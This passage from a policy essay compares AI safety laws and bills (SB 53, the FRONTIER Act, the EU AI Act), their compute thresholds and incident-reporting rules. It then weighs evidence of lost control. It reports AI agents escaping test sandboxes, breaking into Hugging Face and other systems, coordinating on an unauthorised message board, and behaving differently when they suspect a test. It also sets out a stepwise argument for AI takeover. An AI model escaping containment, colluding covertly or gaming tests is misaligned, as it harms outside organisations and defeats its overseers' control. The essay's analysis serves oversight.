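On the day California enacted SB 53, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a federal bill with much broader definitions. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists seven kinds of behaviour that count as a "loss-of-control scenario". Some are grave, such as subverting a shutdown mechanism, but the list also covers ordinary errors. A system qualifies if it "behaves contrary to its instruction", which arguably includes a chatbot writing 600 words when its user asked for 500.

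The bill is also unusual in defining superintelligence. To qualify, a system must be able to work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that could get round human control. The senators describe that last ability as "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity", which makes danger part of the definition. A superintelligent system whose developers had proved it safe might therefore not qualify.

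Developers would have to put their models through a testing programme at the Department of Energy or pay at least $1 million a day. The department would help Congress judge whether AI could "pose existential threats to humanity" and draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. The bill treats existential threats as a subject for study. A company would break the law by refusing to take part in the programme or by deploying a model without doing so, but not by creating such a threat.

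The leading House bill of 2026, the FRONTIER Act, is closer to California's law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, among its sponsors, and it was still with House committees in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, adds help with cyber weapons to the list of dangerous acts, and excludes a fall in a company's share price from property damage.

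The sponsors also say how much risk is acceptable, which neither California nor the EU does. They consider a developer's precautions adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. For a modest harm, such as a 1% chance of $2 billion in damage, the expected loss is $20 million, which the benefits of a popular model could easily exceed.

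The method stops giving a usable answer when the harm is extinction. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 8,000 lives, and a one-in-a-thousand chance is eight million. Nobody can measure which probability is closer to the truth for a given model, so whoever picks the probability largely decides the result. The sponsors also don't say whether the calculation includes people in other countries, who would bear most of the loss.

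Independent verification organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would assess the largest developers against this standard at least every six months. If one found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the secretary could then suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use, at first for up to 45 days and then by a final order lasting 90 days. Renewing that order would require new findings, and the secretary would have to justify it if the developer challenged it.

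This power could stop a frontier company, but only temporarily. In return, the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, and the summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Senators were working on a similar bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that their draft combined a duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models and an override of state laws.

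| Text and status | Harm named | Deaths or dollars | Models covered | Main duty | Clause on international cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked) | Serious risk to security, the economy or public health and safety | None | Over 10^26 operations, as an interim test | Report on training and safety tests | Officials to work with allies on common standards |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Systemic risk | None | Presumption above 10^25; the Commission can add others | Assess and reduce risks; report serious incidents | Codes to take account of international approaches |
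| California's SB 53 (in force) | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Over 10^26 | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents | None |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Catastrophic risk | Follows California | Over 10^26 | As in California, with faster reports | None |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (proposed 2025) | Adverse AI incidents, including loss of control | None | Over 10^26 | Take part in federal testing before deployment | None |
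| FRONTIER Act (proposed 2026) | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Over 10^26 | Framework, audit and incident reports; outside verification for the largest | None |

### A model between two thresholds

All these texts use compute to decide which models to cover, as does South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. Compute is attractive because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. California's legislators told officials to consider three things when they review the state's definitions each year: whether developers can tell in advance if a model will be covered, how simple the definitions are, and whether outsiders can check the result. But compute is only a proxy for capability. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls it "one of the relevant approximations".

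If a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model, it exceeds the EU's threshold by a factor of eight, so under the European Commission's *Article 51* officials presume that the model has high-impact capabilities. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks and can then try to show that the model should not be classified this way. Until it succeeds, it must assess and reduce systemic risks if it offers the model in Europe.

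In California the same model is at 80% of the threshold, so it is not a frontier model. The company need not publish a transparency report on it or report its failures. SB 53 also counts later training. If the company uses another 3 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, the total becomes 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered.

The EU and California may calculate different computation totals for the same model. The EU counts the computation a developer uses to generate synthetic training data, which can be large if a bigger model generates the data. California's definition mentions the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other modifications, but not synthetic data. A company could therefore train a very capable small model on synthetic data and report a low total in California.

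The American threshold of 10^26 training operations may already be too high. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer operations than that. A law that defines frontier models by this threshold therefore does not cover some of the models at the frontier.

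SB 53 still applies to Anthropic in part. A company that has trained even one model above the threshold is a frontier developer and, if it is large enough, has to publish a framework. But the framework only has to cover its frontier models, and the duties to publish test results and report incidents are limited to those models too. Anthropic can apply its policies to smaller models, and presumably does, but then the public depends on its goodwill, which the legislators were trying to avoid.

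The problem will get worse if training becomes more efficient. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a dangerous ability that takes 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 2026 would take 8 × 10^25 in 2027, which is below the American threshold. By 2030 it would take 10^25, which no longer exceeds the EU's. Meanwhile, developers with plenty of chips would cross the EU's threshold with models nowhere near the frontier.

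How easily officials can correct the threshold therefore matters more than the threshold itself. The Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It can also amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, under a provision reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. In California, officials can only recommend a change to the legislature. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to pass another law to approve it.

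More oddly, the FRONTIER Act requires officials to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which would usually be a reason to lower the compute threshold, but only lets them raise it. This protects smaller companies from new duties, though Congress would have to act whenever a dangerous model turned out to need less compute than expected. The bill's higher tiers, based on revenue and spending, don't solve this problem because they only cover companies that have already trained a model above 10^26.

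Compute thresholds are still worth keeping as a first filter, since they are easy to apply and exempt thousands of developers who pose little danger. They need a second test, either a power to add models based on their capabilities, as in Europe, or a rule that covers every advanced model from a company that spends enough on AI. Both options have gaps, since evaluators can miss a capability and a spending test might not cover a small company that has copied a larger one's methods.

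### An agent that breaks out of a test

The definitions matter most when something goes wrong. Suppose an American developer has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations but has not released it. During a test, an agent running on the model escapes its controlled environment, gets into another company's system and copies some files. Nobody is hurt, and repairs cost $3 million. Several incidents in the summer of 2026 were broadly similar.

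| Law or bill | Would the developer have to report it? | To whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Probably not, unless the agent deceived its developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Probably not, for the same reason | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Illinois's law | Probably not, for the same reason | The state's emergency agency and attorney general | 72 hours |
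| FRONTIER Act, if passed | Yes, if this counts as loss of control | A new under secretary of commerce for AI security | 72 hours |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, if passed | No, although the agent's behaviour fits its definition | Energy secretary, but only on request | No deadline |
| EU AI Act and its Code | Arguable | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; five days for a serious cyber breach under the Code |

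Under SB 53, loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk is also reportable, but the break-in is far too small to qualify easily. The remaining category is deception. A developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert the developer's controls, if the episode shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. An agent that simply found an unsecured route to the internet would not meet the requirement for deception.

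Illinois's definition of an incident also requires death or bodily injury, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. New York's law probably has the same gap, because it closely follows California's. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline starts when the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, according to the insurance publisher IRMI, so a company could not delay reporting by investigating for a month. In all three states, the deadline falls to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The shorter deadlines are an improvement, but they don't apply to events outside the definition.

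The FRONTIER Act's sponsors removed the requirement for an injury. When Rep. Trahan's office launched the bill, it said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, and that such incidents should not stay "behind closed doors". But the bill does not define loss of control, so a developer that shut down an escaped agent after an hour could say it had never lost control of the agent. In August, Democratic congressman Suhas Subramanyam began pushing to add language on containment to the bill, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). A short clause making any escape into outside systems reportable would remove the doubt.

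In Europe the difficulty is timing, because the AI Act does not apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market, although tests in real-world conditions are not exempt. The developer could argue that it had planned a sealed test, and the Commission could reply that the conditions became real when the agent entered somebody else's computers. If the agent had run on a model already on sale in the EU, the case for requiring a report would be much stronger, though lawyers could still argue over whether a break-in that caused $3 million of damage was serious enough.

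The hacked company might have its own duty to tell a regulator, for instance if the files held personal data. The regulator would then learn of the break-in but little about why the agent did it, which only the developer can explain.

If the agent had run on the model from the previous example, at 8 × 10^25 operations, none of the three American incident-reporting regimes with a 10^26 threshold would have covered it, even if someone had died. In California, reports about such models are "encouraged, but not required".

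### What legislators say about other countries

Biden's order had the fullest provisions on cooperation. One section directed the State and Commerce departments to work with allies on a common framework for managing AI's risks and on global technical standards. Those provisions lapsed when Trump revoked the order. EU legislators tasked their AI Board, which represents the member states, with helping the Commission cooperate with foreign authorities and international organisations, but they did not specify what the EU should ask for.

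Congress has come close to writing its own clause. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a 269-page draft from June 2026 that devoted a title to research, development and international cooperation. July's FRONTIER Act has no section on the subject. Its sponsors may have wanted a shorter bill that could pass, or seen little point in telling this White House to negotiate.

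International standards can still enter American law indirectly. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate such standards into their frameworks, and California officials must consider thresholds in international standards when they review the state's definitions. The FRONTIER Act has a similar provision on widely accepted international practices. If Britain's AI Security Institute and its partners agreed on a standard test for loss of control, a large developer in San Francisco would have to state publicly what it does about that standard, however little that is, even if the United States had signed no agreement.

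Incident reports are harder to share across borders. California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services may send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies. SB 53 does not mention foreign governments, so if the agent had entered a hospital's computers in Nairobi, Kenyan officials would have no right to see the report. New York's office has more freedom because it may share reports with "other governmental entities at its discretion", which could include foreign ones.

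A single federal reporting office would help here, whatever the merits of overriding state laws. Kenya or Norway could make an arrangement with one federal under secretary more easily than with separate agencies in California, New York and Illinois. Congress would only need to let that official warn an affected government, and to set a deadline for the warning.

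## How strong the evidence of lost control is

Governments that warn about losing control of AI now cite real break-ins by AI models to support three claims: that models sometimes act against their developers' wishes, that developers cannot reliably prevent this, and that the result could be an irreversible catastrophe. The evidence is very good for the first claim and fairly good for the second. It is only indirect for the third, and a minister can cite a hacked website as a warning of the end of civilisation without explaining how one could lead to the other.

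### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well two of its models could hack. It ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment meant to have no connection to the internet, and switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. Agents running on the models escaped the sandbox, attacked OpenAI's own research systems and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the agents did this while trying to solve the test problems. Most of the activity came from a research model used only inside the company, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

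The agents also worked together on a hack that lasted several days, coordinating it on a shared message board that nobody had authorised, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, carried out the investigation.

Hugging Face reported the intrusion, and about a week later, on 21 July, OpenAI said that its models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company saw models escaping their sandbox in late May but let the evaluation continue. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed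 to act on.

The damage is harder to establish. OpenAI has said that its agents also got into other services (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other*). *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* (Cross, 2026), an unconfirmed account, says that Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its systems. That would be expensive for one company, but nobody appears to have been hurt.

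A month earlier, in June, an OpenAI agent had got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Either OpenAI noticed the breach late or it told Australia late.

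*OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, had hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a different kind of failure. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation but had connected them to the internet by mistake. It found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on recklessly, though they did not try to hide what they did.

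The UN scientific panel's September brief on AI agents described the Hugging Face breach. This gave governments without their own testers an account that came from neither the company responsible nor a rival state.

### Is this disobedience?

A sceptic can fairly argue that the hacking incident was a laboratory accident caused by poor containment, because OpenAI had asked its models to hack and had turned off some of the safeguards. OpenAI supports part of this argument by saying that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe.

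The agents were supposed to solve the problems inside the sandbox, but they went around the controls meant to keep them there. OpenAI first treated the breach mainly as a security problem and then changed its mind. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the breach to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks" and calls it the most severe activity of this kind OpenAI has identified. OpenAI had little to gain from describing its own models as misaligned when it could have blamed a faulty sandbox.

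The safeguards in public products are also less comforting than they sound. The strongest model was in internal research, where OpenAI's protection was weaker.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI treated the problem as mostly prosaic and published almost none of the models' own reasoning. The complaint about disclosure is a good one, because outsiders need that reasoning to judge whether an agent that breaks into a website is cheating on a test or pursuing something of its own. The difference matters a great deal for predicting what a stronger agent would do. The public evidence so far looks more like cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among its explanations, meaning roughly that the agents had no acceptable way to give up.

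Nobody outside the companies knows how common such behaviour is. OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). That would be a very bad record over a thousand runs and a very good one for software over a hundred million, though perhaps still not good enough for software that can hack. The true number of cases is probably higher, since Australia's case took months to become public.

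This evidence makes it hard to deny that advanced models sometimes do serious things their developers don't want. Several companies have reported this in their own models, outside investigators have examined the most serious case, and the victims were real organisations.

### Whether developers can prevent it

Burnham based his November warning on a four-page letter from AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. They announced it in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The letter is the most important official assessment of the problem so far.

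The directors wrote that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They also cited AISI's finding that the length of cyber task a model could complete by itself was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still, according to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Doubling every eight months multiplies task length by about 2.8 in a year, compared with more than five when it doubles every five months.

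The directors qualified their warning that capabilities could outpace oversight with the words "though remain highly uncertain", The Straits Times reported. They wrote only that there was no reliable evidence that safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. That doesn't show the techniques will fail, though a regulator would not license an aircraft without evidence that it was safe. The directors gave no probability, and the passages Burnham read out don't mention extinction. They called the consequences "potentially significant", which could describe a wave of cyber attacks. Still, the directors have seen more unreleased models than almost anyone outside the companies, so their worry deserves more weight than a commentator's.

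The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio and more than a hundred other experts published in February, was less alarming about current systems. It judged that they lacked the abilities needed to escape human control permanently, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. It also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so testing before release could miss a dangerous ability. The break-ins came several months later. They show how quickly the relevant abilities have improved, but they don't refute the judgement about permanent escape, because people regained control.

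One set of tests, however, suggests that a developer that understands the problem can reduce it. Anthropic gave its models a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded how often they used files or passwords from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and its successor, Mythos 5.2, in 3.1%, a more than tenfold reduction within months, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But a model that does this in about one scenario in 32 is still far from reliable as an agent that works all day, even if the scenarios were more tempting than ordinary work.

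The newer model also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its real behaviour harder to predict. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher argues that if models recognise tests, they will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not, and further experiments will reveal "almost nothing new" about how they would act without human constraints.

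This may be right, but it is an awkward argument to give a government, because no test result could ever be reassuring if bad behaviour proves that a model is dangerous and good behaviour only proves that it detected the test. The researcher's point supports looking for better evidence, such as incident rates in ordinary use, or checks on a model's internal workings that don't depend on its behaviour. It does not by itself support a high estimate of the danger. In *Flying blind into the AI age*, the Oxford researchers Osborne and Barez (2026) also call for better measurement.

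The claim that developers cannot reliably prevent misbehaviour holds up for now. The AI Security Institute says in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers "cannot yet guarantee" that agents will always behave as intended, and it mentions an incident during its own testing. Whether this will still be true of the models of 2028 depends partly on how quickly those models arrive.

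### How fast AI is speeding up AI research

METR has published the best measurements. On 5 November 2026, after seeing internal data from Anthropic, it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* is hard for others to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers accelerate.

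METR also measures models' "time horizons". A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 20 November 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the figure is doubling about every 3.6 months.

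These figures are measurements, or at least estimates from data, but extending the trend is a forecast. If the time horizon keeps doubling at the same rate for another year, it will reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. If the doubling slows to once every eight months, it will reach about 76 hours. Both would be impressive, but only the faster rate suggests that a model could soon take over a research project from beginning to end, and it would still fail half the time.

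Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. On 10 November the company said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, though it had not yet observed enough in current ones. Companies have legal reasons to be careful in such filings, so the statement is evidence that a leading developer expects rapid acceleration, but it does not measure that acceleration.

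Doubling the speed of research is also not the same as recursive self-improvement, in which research keeps accelerating because each improvement in the models makes the next one come sooner. That may not happen if new ideas become harder to find, or if researchers have to wait for computing power to run experiments. Progress would then settle at a faster but steady pace. METR's figures are compatible with both continued acceleration and a steady pace.

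### The steps from fast research to catastrophe

Even runaway progress would not be a catastrophe by itself. The argument that it could lead to one needs roughly five further steps:

1. **Breadth.** AI becomes very capable at open-ended work in the real world, such as strategy and persuasion, as well as at tasks with checkable answers.
2. **Lasting aims.** Some systems pursue goals that conflict with people's interests over long periods, instead of only cutting corners on the task in front of them.
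3. **Failed oversight.** Developers don't notice, or they notice and carry on.
4. **Power.** The systems gain enough money, computing power, infrastructure or human help to withstand attempts to stop them.
5. **No recovery.** People cannot shut the systems down or regain control later, even after they understand what has happened.

The summer's incidents mainly support the third step. OpenAI saw signs of trouble in May and let the evaluation continue, which is roughly what a busy company would do if the argument were right. The incidents also lend a little support to the fourth step, since agents gained access to systems they had no right to use. They are ambiguous on the second step and count against the fifth, because OpenAI stopped its agents and Hugging Face is still running.

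Informed people disagree so much about the chance of catastrophe partly because moderate differences about each step multiply into a very large difference in the result. If each of the five steps has a 90% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of catastrophe is 59%. At 50% per step it is 3%, and at 20% it is about one in 3,000. The calculation can mislead, because splitting an argument into more steps makes the total look smaller. It also leaves out other routes to disaster, including gradual dependence on AI that never involves a hostile system.

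Nobody has measured these probabilities. Geoffrey Hinton's figure of 10% within a decade and figures close to zero are both expert judgements. Campaigners sometimes present the matter as more settled than it is. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) begins its case against AI that builds itself with the words "Experts agree", but experts don't agree on how likely a runaway process is. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave only about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029.

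### The sceptics' case and the replies

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make the best-argued case against expecting a sudden catastrophe. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they don't assume this will lead to superintelligence, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend mostly on how quickly people and organisations change, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence.

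Their point about verifiable tasks is a serious objection to the first step, breadth. A model can practise mathematics or programming millions of times because a computer can mark the answers, but nobody can mark a plan for taking over a country that way. METR's headline figure also comes from checkable tasks, so it may be weak evidence about the abilities that a catastrophe would require. METR replies that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. The size of the remaining gap is still unclear, and may remain so for some time because those tasks are hard to score.

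Their argument that organisations change slowly is more convincing for jobs and economic growth than for loss of control. A hospital may take ten years to reorganise around AI, and AI will change its work only gradually during that time. But the agents came into Hugging Face from outside. It had not adopted OpenAI's research model, so slow adoption gave no protection. Slowness may even have made things worse, since organisations that are slow to adopt AI are often also slow to fix their computers. Kapoor and his colleagues could answer that this is why they want more resilience, which people who fear catastrophe largely want too.

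Another reply to the sceptics is that they have been wrong about the pace of AI before. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most people, including most AI experts, had underestimated AI's progress. A government should therefore distrust confident claims that some ability is decades away. But the forecasts were mostly about test scores and revenue, so their errors don't show that forecasters also underestimated how likely AI is to seize power.

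AI companies may exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful, to win rules that only they can afford to follow, or to gain support against Chinese rivals. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, argues that governments should take Anthropic's warning seriously but not let it become a pretext for entrenching American laboratories. This seems the right balance, because an executive's motives are a reason to discount the executive's predictions, but not a break-in that the victim reported before the company did.

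The OpenAI researcher who wrote the personal statement also concedes to the critics that current models need far more data than a person to become competent, and that they learn only superficially after training. The researcher used to think such limits made language models less dangerous, but no longer does, because models can become better at steering events in the world while still learning inefficiently. That is plausible, since a chess program learns from vastly more games than a grandmaster and still wins. But chess has fixed rules and a clear result, so the question is still how well AI will do at tasks that have neither.

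### What should change a government's mind

Officials who accept all this could reasonably put the chance of catastrophe at well under 1% or well over 10%. They should at least be able to name the evidence that would move them. Some of the more useful observations are these:

| Subject | Reason to worry more | Reason to worry less |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Agents with every safeguard running break into outside systems or resist a shutdown | Serious incidents per million tasks fall over several generations of stronger models |
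| Tests | Models behave clearly worse when they do not suspect a test | Testers predict how a model will behave, and months of real use bear them out |
| Pace of research | The twofold speed-up becomes fourfold and then eightfold, with little extra computing power | The speed-up stays near twofold even as companies use much better models |
| Open-ended work | AI runs long projects that have no agreed answer, with few corrections | The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks lasts for years |
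| Recovery | Operators cannot find or stop every copy of an escaped agent for days | Developers rehearse shutdowns against their strongest models, and outsiders confirm that they work |

One more warning from a chief executive should count for little, since governments have already heard many, and so should one more record on a mathematics test. A year with few or no reported failures would be mildly reassuring, but only if companies had to report them. Otherwise, companies might have stopped publishing them.

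The companies hold most of the evidence in the table, including how many tasks their agents perform, how often the agents misbehave and how much faster the research is going. Governments see only what the companies publish, what testers like AISI are allowed to examine, and what victims happen to notice. Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is already exposing the limits of today's testing systems. An official who finds the case for catastrophe too speculative therefore has as much reason to ask for the companies' figures as one who finds it convincing.

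Incident rates and the pace of research could change a government's mind while there was still time to act. But proof that nobody can shut down an escaped system would come too late to be of much use, so a government that waits for it has in effect decided not to act.

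## Whether talk of extinction helps or harms cooperation

Talk of extinction has political effects whether or not the danger is real. Critics say it distracts from the harm AI already does, gives security agencies too much power and benefits the largest AI companies. If they are right, a government that wants other states' help might do better to avoid the word "extinction", even if it takes the risk seriously.

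### Does it distract from present harms?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers. The House of Lords later said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. One of that article's authors goes further, arguing that the existential framing lets rich countries worry about future suffering while staying "ignorant of actual suffering" in poorer ones.

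Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea on 10,800 members of the public in three online experiments in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines with opening lines about existential risk. Others read about immediate risks such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent.

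The table gives the effect of the existential headlines compared with no headlines.

| What participants rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | Not asked | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |
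| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | Not asked | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |

The significance labels correct for the 69 hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi registered in advance. Without that correction, three or four would appear significant by chance alone at the usual 5% standard. Even the main effect is a bit fragile, because it was not significant after the correction when participants in June used a ten-point scale.

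Only the fall of 0.42 in May supports the critics. It was just short of statistical significance and did not reappear in the larger June sample. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make readers stop caring about bias or lost jobs, though a small effect is still possible.

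The survey results are much weaker evidence about governments than about individuals. A survey participant can rate two dangers nine out of ten each, but a ministry that moves ten testers from discrimination to biological weapons has ten fewer people working on discrimination. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but not as an answer to what happens to official agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

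There is little institutional evidence that talk of extinction displaces work on harms such as bias. Britain's AI Security Institute dropped bias from its work in February 2025, but ministers were then talking mostly about criminals and hostile states, so a narrower idea of security seems a likelier cause. The EU's AI Act covers both discrimination and loss of control. A proper test would track staff and grants in several countries from before 2023, and nobody seems to have done one.

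Talk of extinction does not seem to have crowded other AI topics out of public debate, at least in Sweden. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) covers 74 Swedish articles published after ChatGPT appeared. Coders put 16 under ethics, 10 under regulation and 9 under risk, the category that included warnings about humanity's survival.

Critics also say that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which pulls attention from real harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people worry. But it accepts that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from present harms.

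Governments may not have to choose between addressing AI's current harms and reducing existential risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present-day AI can make other existential risks worse. For example, disinformation that destroys trust in health officials would make a deadly pandemic harder to contain. A government that accepts this argument could fund work on disinformation partly to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

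### Does it feed an arms race?

Securitisation theory explains how a warning can concentrate power. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other scholars of the Copenhagen School set it out in the 1990s. They argue that an issue becomes a matter of security through the way people talk about it. A leader says that something threatens the survival of the nation, or of something else people value, and that ordinary procedures are too slow. If the audience accepts this, the leader can take exceptional measures, such as ruling by emergency order or keeping decisions secret. In this theory, an "existential" threat is one that endangers the survival of whatever the leader wants to protect, which need not be humanity.

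*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) applies the theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. A teacher who uses AI every day can check a frightening speech about it against experience, but hardly anyone has experience of AGI, so abstract warnings about it meet little resistance. The paper lists visa limits on Chinese AI researchers among the measures this kind of fear has made possible.

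In October 2026 Emmanuel Macron devoted a whole defence council, a closed meeting that the French president chairs, to AI. Loupia (2026), in *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*, points out that the National Assembly had still not debated in full session a cybersecurity law that companies' security duties depend on, nearly two years after the EU's deadline. The issue got the president's attention in private while ordinary legislation waited, which is roughly what critics of securitisation fear. The American order in June to suspend two of Anthropic's models fits securitisation theory even better.

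But the American government did not justify that order by warning of extinction. Donald Trump dismisses extinction and still promises to win the race to superintelligence, so a government can race without the existential framing. It matters more who the speaker says is in danger, and from what. The natural response to a threat from a rival's AI is to build faster, but the rival has a reason to listen if the warning is that uncontrolled AI threatens everyone. Peter Kyle's 2025 Munich speech combined the two arguments.

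Warnings of human extinction can backfire, because a general who hears that AI could overpower everyone may conclude that it could overpower the enemy. As a crude illustration, suppose a government values a lead over its rival at 10 and counts a disaster that destroys both countries as a loss of 1,000. Racing is then worthwhile only if it adds less than 1% to the chance of that disaster. Officials who think it adds 0.1% will race, while those who think it adds 5% will look for a deal. Warnings therefore help cooperation if they persuade both governments. If they persuade only one, that government may slow down alone and lose its lead, or keep racing despite its misgivings.

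Many specialists share the concern about concentrated power. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose their three greatest worries for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24. Weapons and cyber attacks came first, with 26.8%, and centralised power second, with 23.5%. A government that responds to the threat of weapons and cyber attacks by keeping frontier AI under a few security officials could centralise power further.

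### What national texts emphasise

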